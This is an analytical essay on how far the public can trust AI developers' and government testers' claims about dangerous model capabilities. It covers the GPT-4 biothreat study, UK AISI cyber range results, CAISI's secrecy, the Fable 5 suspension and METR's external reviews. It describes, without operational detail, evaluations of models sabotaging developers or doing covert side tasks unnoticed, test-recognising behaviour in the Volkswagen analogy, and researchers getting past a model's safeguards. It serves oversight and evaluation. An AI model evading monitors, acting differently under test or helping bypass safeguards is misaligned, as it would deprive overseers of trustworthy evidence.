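### Reasons to play risk down, and to play it up

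The most familiar reason for a company to misjudge its product's danger is that it wants to sell the product. An AI developer that admits a model has crossed a threshold also has to pay for safeguards, which annoy legitimate customers by refusing some of their requests. The admission may also attract regulators. When OpenAI reported in early 2024 that GPT-4 gave little help with biological threats, Semafor quoted Gizmodo's comment that OpenAI was trying to ease concerns under pressure from policymakers.

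Developers can also gain by making their models sound dangerous. A frightening announcement brings free publicity, and investors may conclude that a model able to break into any computer can also do a great deal of paid work. Warnings may also lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. In June 2026, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons. They warned that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on many questions. Such laws might well suit these companies, the three largest American developers, but their leaders would also ask for them if they were sincerely worried. They had some evidence for their warning, since leading models beat the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test.

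Critics accused OpenAI of playing down biological risk in 2024, and a critic could accuse it of playing the risk up in 2026. Either accusation might be right, but if a critic can find a selfish motive for anything a company might say, a motive does not show which statements are false. Asking what the company gains from a particular claim helps more.

Developers are most tempted to exaggerate in cybersecurity, because the skill that makes a model dangerous is close to the one customers pay for. Claiming that a model can find thousands of flaws in other people's software also implies that it understands software very well. In biology the dangerous skill is further from what most customers want, although OpenAI now sells a model for drug development and has some reason to advertise the model's biological ability. Developers are most tempted to understate danger when placing a model just below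 a threshold that would be expensive to cross. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is an example, which is a reason to want outside evidence but not to think the judgement is wrong.

Exaggerating danger also hurts developers, which makes it less likely that fear is mainly a sales technique. Few businesses want to buy a product its maker calls a weapon, and a company that keeps announcing dangers invites governments to restrict it. Developers also publish some things that are hard to explain as marketing, such as admissions of errors in their own tests.

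Newport's rule is that readers should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say until someone has verified it independently. This is sensible for launch-day headlines but too strict as a general rule. In the worked example, even a vague warning from a company with a stake in the matter doubled the odds. Readers who followed the rule would also ignore the most useful kind of company statement, one that damages the company. And if they ignored a claim of danger, they would go back to believing that the model is probably harmless, which may be a worse mistake than believing an advertisement.

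Newport's own use of the rule led to a partly right answer. He suggested that Mythos Preview might be best understood as Claude Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. Later tests supported his doubt that Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was unique, but they also showed a real improvement in its ability to write attacks.

### Do costly acts make a claim more believable?

Claims are easy to make, so outsiders often look at what a developer has given up. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Security companies would presumably have paid for those abilities, so OpenAI gave up some revenue.

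The usual reply is that restricting a product can also help sell it. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April got heavy press coverage, and it may have cost little if, as the Financial Times' sources said, the company was short of computing capacity anyway. OpenAI announced alongside Astra that it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Companies often launch expensive products with a limited release, followed by a wider one for approved customers.

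Economists have a test for deciding between these readings. An act is good evidence for a claim only if someone making the claim falsely would find the act less worthwhile. Michael Spence's well-known argument, which Milgrom mentions, is that a degree can show an employer that a worker is talented even if the course taught nothing useful. Studying takes talented people less effort, so untalented people don't find it worthwhile to copy them.

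Restricting Astra only partly passes this test. A company that privately thought its model harmless would lose the same sales and get the same publicity as one that sincerely thought its model dangerous. But the sincere company would also avoid the risk that criminals will use its product for a disastrous attack, so it has one more reason to restrict the model. If, for illustration, a sincere company would restrict its model 80% of the time and an exaggerating one 40% of the time, the restriction would double the odds that the company was sincere. That is some evidence, but no stronger than "cannot rule it out" was in the worked example.

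Later events can strengthen or weaken the case for believing a developer's claim. A restriction that outlasts the publicity is more convincing than one that ends when the company has enough computers to serve everyone. If a company lifts its limits as soon as a rival sells something similar, its motives are harder to interpret. It may have exaggerated the danger to attract customers, but withholding a tool also does much less good once attackers can buy a similar one elsewhere.

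Even a large sacrifice by a company shows only that it believes what it says. The scientists who withheld the sequence of a new botulinum toxin in 2013 presumably believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it, but they were mistaken.

### Drugs, cigarettes and cars

Other industries have a longer record of telling the public about the dangers of their own products. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

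The best general evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies that the manufacturer paid for were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study quality could not explain the difference. The bias could have come from other choices, such as which rival drug a company compared with its own or which results it published.

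An AI developer makes similar choices when it picks its tests and sets its own thresholds, and a reader who finds nothing wrong with the published method can still miss a slant in those choices. The 34% difference in the review is a reason to give companies' research less weight, but not to ignore it. A reader who rejected every company-funded trial would lose a great deal of sound evidence about medicines.

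Merck's painkiller Vioxx is an extreme case of a developer's claims about its own product coming into doubt. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, those taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. In 2005, the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that the article on the trial had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Its authors replied that these had happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Merck had already withdrawn the drug in 2004, after another of its own trials found more heart attacks and strokes.

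Tobacco companies influenced reviews of the evidence as well as individual studies. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had industry links, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Both groups could draw on the same published research, so the authors' interests seem to have mattered more than the evidence here.

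Volkswagen's case most closely resembles a problem with AI tests. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million diesel cars had software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce the car's pollution during it. US regulators said some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring emissions while driving. An outsider can't make a similar check without being able to compare the model a developer tested with the one it sells.

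These comparisons have limits. Drug, tobacco and car companies nearly always gained by hiding danger, while AI developers sometimes gain by announcing it, so outsiders need to allow for both understatement and exaggeration. The other industries also could not claim that publishing their data would help someone commit murder. The harm they did eventually showed up in hospital records and exhaust measurements, whereas a mistaken claim about biological weapons might produce no visible evidence for years, or might produce it all at once. Finally, the famous scandals are cases where someone caught the company, so they show that deception can happen on a large scale but not how common it is. The Cochrane review is a better guide to its frequency.

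### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

An early AI study shows how much outsiders can learn from partial evidence. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) described a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and half students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, and experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

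On average, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI said neither difference was statistically significant and summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift". It withheld the tasks and the marking scheme because it considered them information hazards, but published the scores and explained its statistics.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, soon objected to a footnote. OpenAI had run many separate tests, and with enough tests some will come out positive by luck. To guard against this, OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% standard by the number of tests. With ten tests, each has to meet a standard of 0.5%. Marcus argued that no correction was needed because OpenAI was really asking one question, whether the model makes people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged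 in the footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Marcus guessed that the mistake was not deliberate.

He was right on the main point. OpenAI itself wrote that missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm, which is a good reason not to use a correction that makes dangers harder to detect. With only 25 people in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a moderate effect, so the data could not support the words "at most".

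Some of Marcus's other arguments went too far. He noted that four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it, and suggested this could mean the model made success four times as likely. But if GPT-4 made no difference, a split of five successes at least that favourable to it would still occur about one time in six. He also compared the GPT-4 group's better results on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include slightly better biologists would tend to lead on every task.

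Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, agreed that the uncorrected result would have been significant. He thought OpenAI had also overstated its conclusion because the trial measured access to information, not the ability to make anything. He made the same complaint about the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that had announced, after its own study, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. RAND had no chatbot to sell, so commercial interest is not the only possible cause of an overstated conclusion. Walsh still expected people to remain suspicious of safety studies that companies fund themselves. But he pointed out that paying universities or nonprofits to do the work would not in itself give them access to unreleased models like the one OpenAI's biologists used.

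Marcus could correct OpenAI's conclusion without seeing the tasks because OpenAI had published the scores and a footnote that counted against that conclusion. Neither would have helped anyone make a weapon.

### Which claims deserve more trust

A developer's unchecked claim deserves the most weight when the company would rather not make it. Two examples are Anthropic's account of its crop disease exercise and OpenAI's account of its flawed protein test. A company trying only to look good would probably have left both out, though a clever one could admit small faults to hide large ones.

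Specific claims that others can check soon also deserve a good deal of trust, even before anyone does. A false score on a benchmark that SecureBio also runs would quickly embarrass the developer. So would a false description of a software flaw, if the developer has promised to publish the flaw within 90 days and usually keeps such promises.

When a company backs a claim of danger with a lasting and expensive restriction, that is fairly good evidence that it is worried. Outsiders should be more cautious about claims of how large the danger is. These include totals of undisclosed flaws, especially those announced on launch day, because the company benefits from a high count and outsiders can't check it. The same caution applies to accounts of what a blocked user intended, which depend on the company's reading of private conversations.

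Once a company has said "we cannot rule it out" about several models, the statement deserves very little weight as evidence about any one of them. It is mainly useful for learning which safeguards the company has decided to apply.

Claims that a model is not dangerous need the most independent support. The company benefits from making them, they depend on how hard its testers tried, and errors in them may go unnoticed for years. When such a claim puts a model just below a threshold that would be expensive to cross and rests on a few experts whose work outsiders cannot see, it should lower an outsider's estimate of the danger slightly at most. If the company does not describe the tests, the claim should barely change that estimate.

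## What does testing by government institutes add?

Government laboratories seem well placed to provide independent support for a developer's claims because they have no model to sell, their staff can hold security clearances, and developers sometimes let them test versions that customers never see. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, both tested leading models in 2026. UK AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview in some detail. CAISI stopped publishing in June, and since then the public has learned about its work mainly from the companies it tests and from unnamed officials.

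### UK AISI's results on Claude Mythos Preview

In April most people could only read Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model and ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

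Those tasks test single skills, whereas a real attack on a company requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

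A mistake in Anthropic's tests would not carry over to this one, because AISI built the network and ran the attempts itself. But with only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is a steadier measure because every attempt contributes to it, and Mythos Preview also leads on it.

AISI acknowledged that its network was easier to attack than a real one. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems under those conditions, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This claim is narrower than most of Anthropic's, and it does not show how many of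 the thousands of flaws the company reported are serious.

AISI was just as careful in interpreting a failure. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI also expected scores to improve with more computing, since they were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

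*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's May report on a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anyone who had taken the April failure on Cooling Tower as proof of inability would have been wrong about the next version within weeks. The rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress, because two equally able versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, because no model had completed that test before.

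The newer version also did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both models "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. This agrees with Epoch AI's index.

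AISI's April post gives the number of attempts, the computing budget and the main results, and refers readers to a paper that describes the network. It includes no transcripts, so readers cannot see where a failed attempt went wrong. The post covers only cybersecurity. A tester can describe an invented network without exposing a real target, but an equally realistic biological test would involve real organisms and methods. The institute could still publish the scores from a biological test, which would provide the kind of outside assessment that Mythos 5.1 lacked.

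Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so AISI could test it only because Anthropic agreed. AISI can criticise Anthropic's claims in public, but it will also want access to the next model. Readers can't tell whether that affects its wording, although its post does not look slanted in anyone's favour, since it reports both a record score and a failure.

### How CAISI stopped publishing

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the centre had run more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also gave it versions with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Almost no other outside tester gets conditions this good. But the article gives no figure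 for how many of the evaluations the public could read, so the total shows only how much testing CAISI did.

The public reports stopped the next month. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out an executive order that President Trump had just signed. White House officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. The centre continued to test models internally.

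The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and a White House spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, supports the Journal's main point, reporting that the centre had still not resumed publishing and that Congress had been asking why since August. The motive is less certain. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, while others were annoyed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

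OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, lobbied to preserve the centre and give it more money. OpenAI may have wanted a tester it finds easy to deal with, but it is at least as likely that it preferred a technical agency it knew to security officials who could delay its releases.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Within days of the halt, the government acted on a misuse finding without publishing any evidence for it. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, to a small group of partners. On 12 June the government put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

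Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Amazon called officials on the night of 11 June to say its researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", and an Anthropic source said they gave no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the concern. Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026) reports that the company received only a verbal description. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix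 any flaws.

| Who | What they made public | What outsiders still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| US government | That it had a national security concern, and later that it had approved Fable 5 | The concern itself, any test results, the standard for approval |
| Amazon | That governments often ask its advice on security risks | Its report |
| Anthropic | What the technique did, and which other models could do the same | The report, the prompts and the flaws |
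| Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security | Her view that the response was out of proportion to the report | The report, which Anthropic had shown her |
| CAISI | Nothing in its own name, only a verdict that Anthropic passed on | How it tested the safeguards |

Almost all the public evidence therefore came from the company under restriction. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same code.

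Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had reason to want that result, but it is a fair reply to the report as Anthropic described it. As in AISLE's experiment, the other models presumably knew which code to look at, but so did Fable 5. The comparison can't show whether the same trick would have unlocked more serious abilities on a harder target. Anthropic says the trick exposed nothing unique to its strongest model, but officials may have feared otherwise.

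Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She had read the report and did not work for the government or Amazon, so her opinion deserves more weight than a commentator's. But Anthropic chose whom to show the report to, and it might not have publicised a less favourable opinion. A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios the opposite view, that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

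Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its warning went against its financial interest and was probably sincere, whether or not it was right. Amazon said it does not share the details of such discussions.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Gold also reported that a few days earlier the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations, after work on "undisclosed risks".

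Anthropic added that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's testers thought highly of the safeguards that had led the department to restrict the model. The two positions are compatible, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. But readers got the testers' verdict only as a phrase in a company announcement, so they could not see any qualifications the testers made.

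### The framework and the lawsuit

Trump's executive order of 2 June asked developers to volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the rules by the beginning of August but did not publish them. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive".

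On 1 September Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The group objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus found nearly all of them redacted and could learn little beyond the names of two officials taking part in the discussion (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

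The two sides then agreed in September on what the government would look for, but on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's summary of the government's letter, lists what the government withheld, which came to 30 records totaling 60 pages.

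The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it on grounds of national security, a 2015 cybersecurity law and the privacy of internal deliberations. Another record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority but withheld as privileged. The other 28 records, 46 pages in total, are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government also claimed commercial confidentiality for these messages, because the names came from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds, and courts have their own ways of examining such claims.

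The reporting arrangements changed in the same months. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials from CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

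Cairncross reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, his office sent the letter refusing the framework, and he was to supervise some of the centre's senior staff. None of this shows that anyone has altered a test result, but outsiders can no longer treat the centre's silence as independent of the White House's.

### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

The White House has argued that security tests may involve classified information. A spokesperson added that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Classification is a good reason to withhold test methods and specific weaknesses, but the second remark gives hardly any reason to withhold unclassified material.

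A column in Semafor offers a better defence, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so the public is not missing a secret safety standard. It says the real use of early access is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which any state would keep private. This is plausible, but it makes government approval less reassuring. If officials mainly want to learn what a model can do for them, the fact that they let it go on sale is weak evidence that it is safe for everyone else.

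Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should hide details that would help an attacker. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, in Homeland Security Newswire, he objects to hiding everything else, such as the definition of a "covered model" and the criteria for judging one. He worries that people will suspect favouritism when the government clears a model and political motives when it blocks one. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, called the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

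Londoño is right about the definitions, because it is hard to see how knowing which models the rules cover would help anyone attack a computer system. Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is a harder question. Foreign spies would like to know which organisations have early access to a powerful hacking tool, so there may be a security reason to withhold the names as well as the commercial one. Officials have no such reason to withhold the legal basis. A lawyer's private advice may deserve protection, but officials could state in a paragraph which law they think they are using.

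### Which doubts a second tester removes

Government testing removes the most obvious doubt about a developer's claim, that the company evaluated its own model. It can also catch honest errors if the testers use their own tasks and get a version of the model without the usual safeguards. UK AISI's account of Mythos Preview provided such a check for cybersecurity. The institute had no commercial interest in the model and also found a clear improvement, which made Anthropic's April announcement harder to dismiss as marketing, as some people had done.

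But a government has its own interests, which can favor approving a model or blocking it. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China, which is a reason to approve models quickly. It has also been feuding with Anthropic. In April, within days of the arrival of CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, the White House asked him to resign, and some officials told the Journal that the feud was the reason. When the administration suspended Anthropic's models two months later, outsiders could not see the evidence meant to justify the decision, so they could not rule out that the feud had played a part.

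A government that wants quick releases may be too easily satisfied by its own tests, just as a company may. Approval from such a tester should lower an outsider's estimate of the danger much less than approval from a careful tester. When the test is secret, the outsider cannot tell which kind of tester gave the approval.

Publishing the method lets outsiders judge which kind they are dealing with. UK AISI is also part of a government whose ministers might prefer some results to others. But a slanted result would be harder to hide, because Epoch AI and others test the same models and would notice if its results were badly out of line. By contrast, outsiders have no other results to compare with CAISI's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards.

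Government testers also depend on the companies. After the suspension, Anthropic promised US officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and a large allocation of computing power. This help makes for better tests, but it also means the government relies on the company for much of what it needs to check the company's claims. According to AP, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. On that budget, it could hardly test every major release as thoroughly as AISI tested Mythos Preview, even if it were free to publish.

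Some people quoted by AP think moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. They may be right, and a better-funded CAISI would probably run better tests. The government would then know more about the models, but the public would not unless the centre resumed publishing or let someone outside the administration examine its results.

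## Can someone inspect the evidence on the public's behalf?

People who cannot see evidence held by a developer or government can still learn from a reviewer who has seen it. An attestation is a signed statement in which an outside party confirms that it has seen the withheld material and gives its conclusions. Its value depends on how much the reviewer saw, how freely the reviewer could publish, and whether the reviewer would have noticed a mistake. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has developed the practice furthest, in a series of reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments.

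### What METR saw and asked

METR released three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. Two cover sabotage, meaning harm a model might cause by acting against its developer's wishes, and one covers AI systems taking over research. None covers misuse, but a reviewer of misuse findings would face many of the same difficulties.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team received Anthropic's draft report in August 2025, including the passages the company planned to remove. The team also read a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing group, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy.

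METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions on which its conclusions would depend, and asked the company to confirm each one or explain why it couldn't. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that the company knew of no particular reason why the test results might be misleading. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

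A company could answer such questions untruthfully, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the official answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but the method is sound because employees who haven't seen the company's answers can't simply repeat them.

In answer to METR's questions, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody reading only the public version could have caught the error. However, METR could not directly verify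 Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model.

### Judging the redactions

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it was removing. METR judged them by four criteria, and used the same criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6.

| Criterion | What METR asked | October 2025 | March 2026 |
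|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Small cuts on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Does METR agree with the reasons the company gives in public? | Yes: misuse risk and commercial sensitivity | Mostly, but METR would have labelled the one "public safety" cut as protecting operational security too |
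| Balance | Is the trade-off between the company's interests and the public's reasonable? | Yes | Yes, though the company could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Did the missing text matter to METR's view? | Only the computing estimates and some details of how two models differ | It had no large influence |

The last criterion is the most useful to an outsider, because it shows whether the public text is enough to follow the argument. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to summarise the cuts that mattered, and the final public version described in general terms what the company had shared. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut, so readers knew the surrounding text was complete.

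Such a statement can be very short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with one sentence stating that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything else important to METR's conclusions.

All of this applies only to text a company wrote and then removed. Before the March review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not judge whether those answers belonged in the public report. Anthropic's report for the May review contained no specific redactions to assess, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A company that never writes a sensitive fact into its report has nothing to redact, so a report with no redactions may leave out more than a report with five.

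### Disagreeing in public

METR tries to mark where its opinion depends on information the public can't see, so that readers know which conclusions rest on it. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention had methodological problems, and that the model probably did worse than the company had reported. METR wrote that this slightly reduced its worry about the model and slightly increased its suspicion that other experiments contained errors.

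Other criticisms rested on published facts. Anthropic had cited a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Five had at first given a more positive answer and changed it after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed with the report that the risk from automated research was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the report.

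Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's comments, so the public could have seen only the revised version and a favourable review. METR instead published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one for each draft, and recommends reading the review of the original (METR, 2026). The later review omits two significant and six minor objections that Anthropic's changes had resolved.

METR's published objections make its agreement stronger evidence, since they show that it notices errors and reports them. It is not what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", which would agree with a claim whether it was true or false. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times. That could be because the risk really was low, or because a reviewer that depends on a company for access tends to agree with it. Three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

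### What would change for biology

METR's staff are experts on AI models, but someone reviewing biological findings would also need to judge whether a model's plan would work in a laboratory, and few people are likely to be good at both. Some of the relevant evidence is classified, so a full review might require security clearance, which a government institute's staff can get more easily than a nonprofit's.

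Anthropic has begun having SecureBio review its risk reports. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reported in October that SecureBio had published a pilot review of one report and was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the next report, from August. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

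METR's redaction criteria would probably give less reassuring results for biological findings. Most of Anthropic's cuts in the sabotage reports protected trade secrets and had little effect on the conclusions, but in biology the conclusion may depend most on the withheld material. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 rests largely on how experts rated the model's help with scenarios that outsiders cannot read. An honest reviewer might have to report that the missing text was material, and the public would then depend on the reviewer's judgement.

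Some objections would also be hard to publish. METR could say that a survey was too small, but a biologist who thought a test had skipped the hardest step in making a weapon could not publicly name that step. She could still follow METR's practice of grading each objection as minor, significant or critical, and say whether the developer had answered it.

METR was also reassured that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This would reassure someone reviewing biological risk much less, because an attack would be rare and might take years to prepare.

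### Three levels of access

METR's reviews depended mostly on documents and questions. A reviewer who wants to test the model directly needs other kinds of access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to study it, then combine these into three levels. They wanted to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires.

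| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the evaluator is told | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to it, including versions that don't refuse, read its reasoning, and switch the filters on or off | Main safeguards, topics in the training data, brief assertions about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance that it has no obvious dangerous ability or weakness |
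| AL2 | Also train it further on the evaluator's own data and see how likely it thought each possible next word | Also how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of its full ability and of how well the safeguards hold |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full test reports, transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate, including a check on the developer's results and a search for hidden abilities |

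AL1 is enough to support a claim that a model can do something, but it gives poor support for a claim that it can't. Evaluators who can train the model further and still see it fail have better reason to believe it lacks the ability, so a developer that wants outside support for such a claim should offer at least AL2. Charnock and colleagues also argue that access to the model, information about it and time to study it can't fully replace one another. For example, an evaluator with every document but only ordinary access to the model could easily miss a hidden backdoor.

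Evaluators often get less than AL1. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its September release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release, which is much better but still only about 15 business days.

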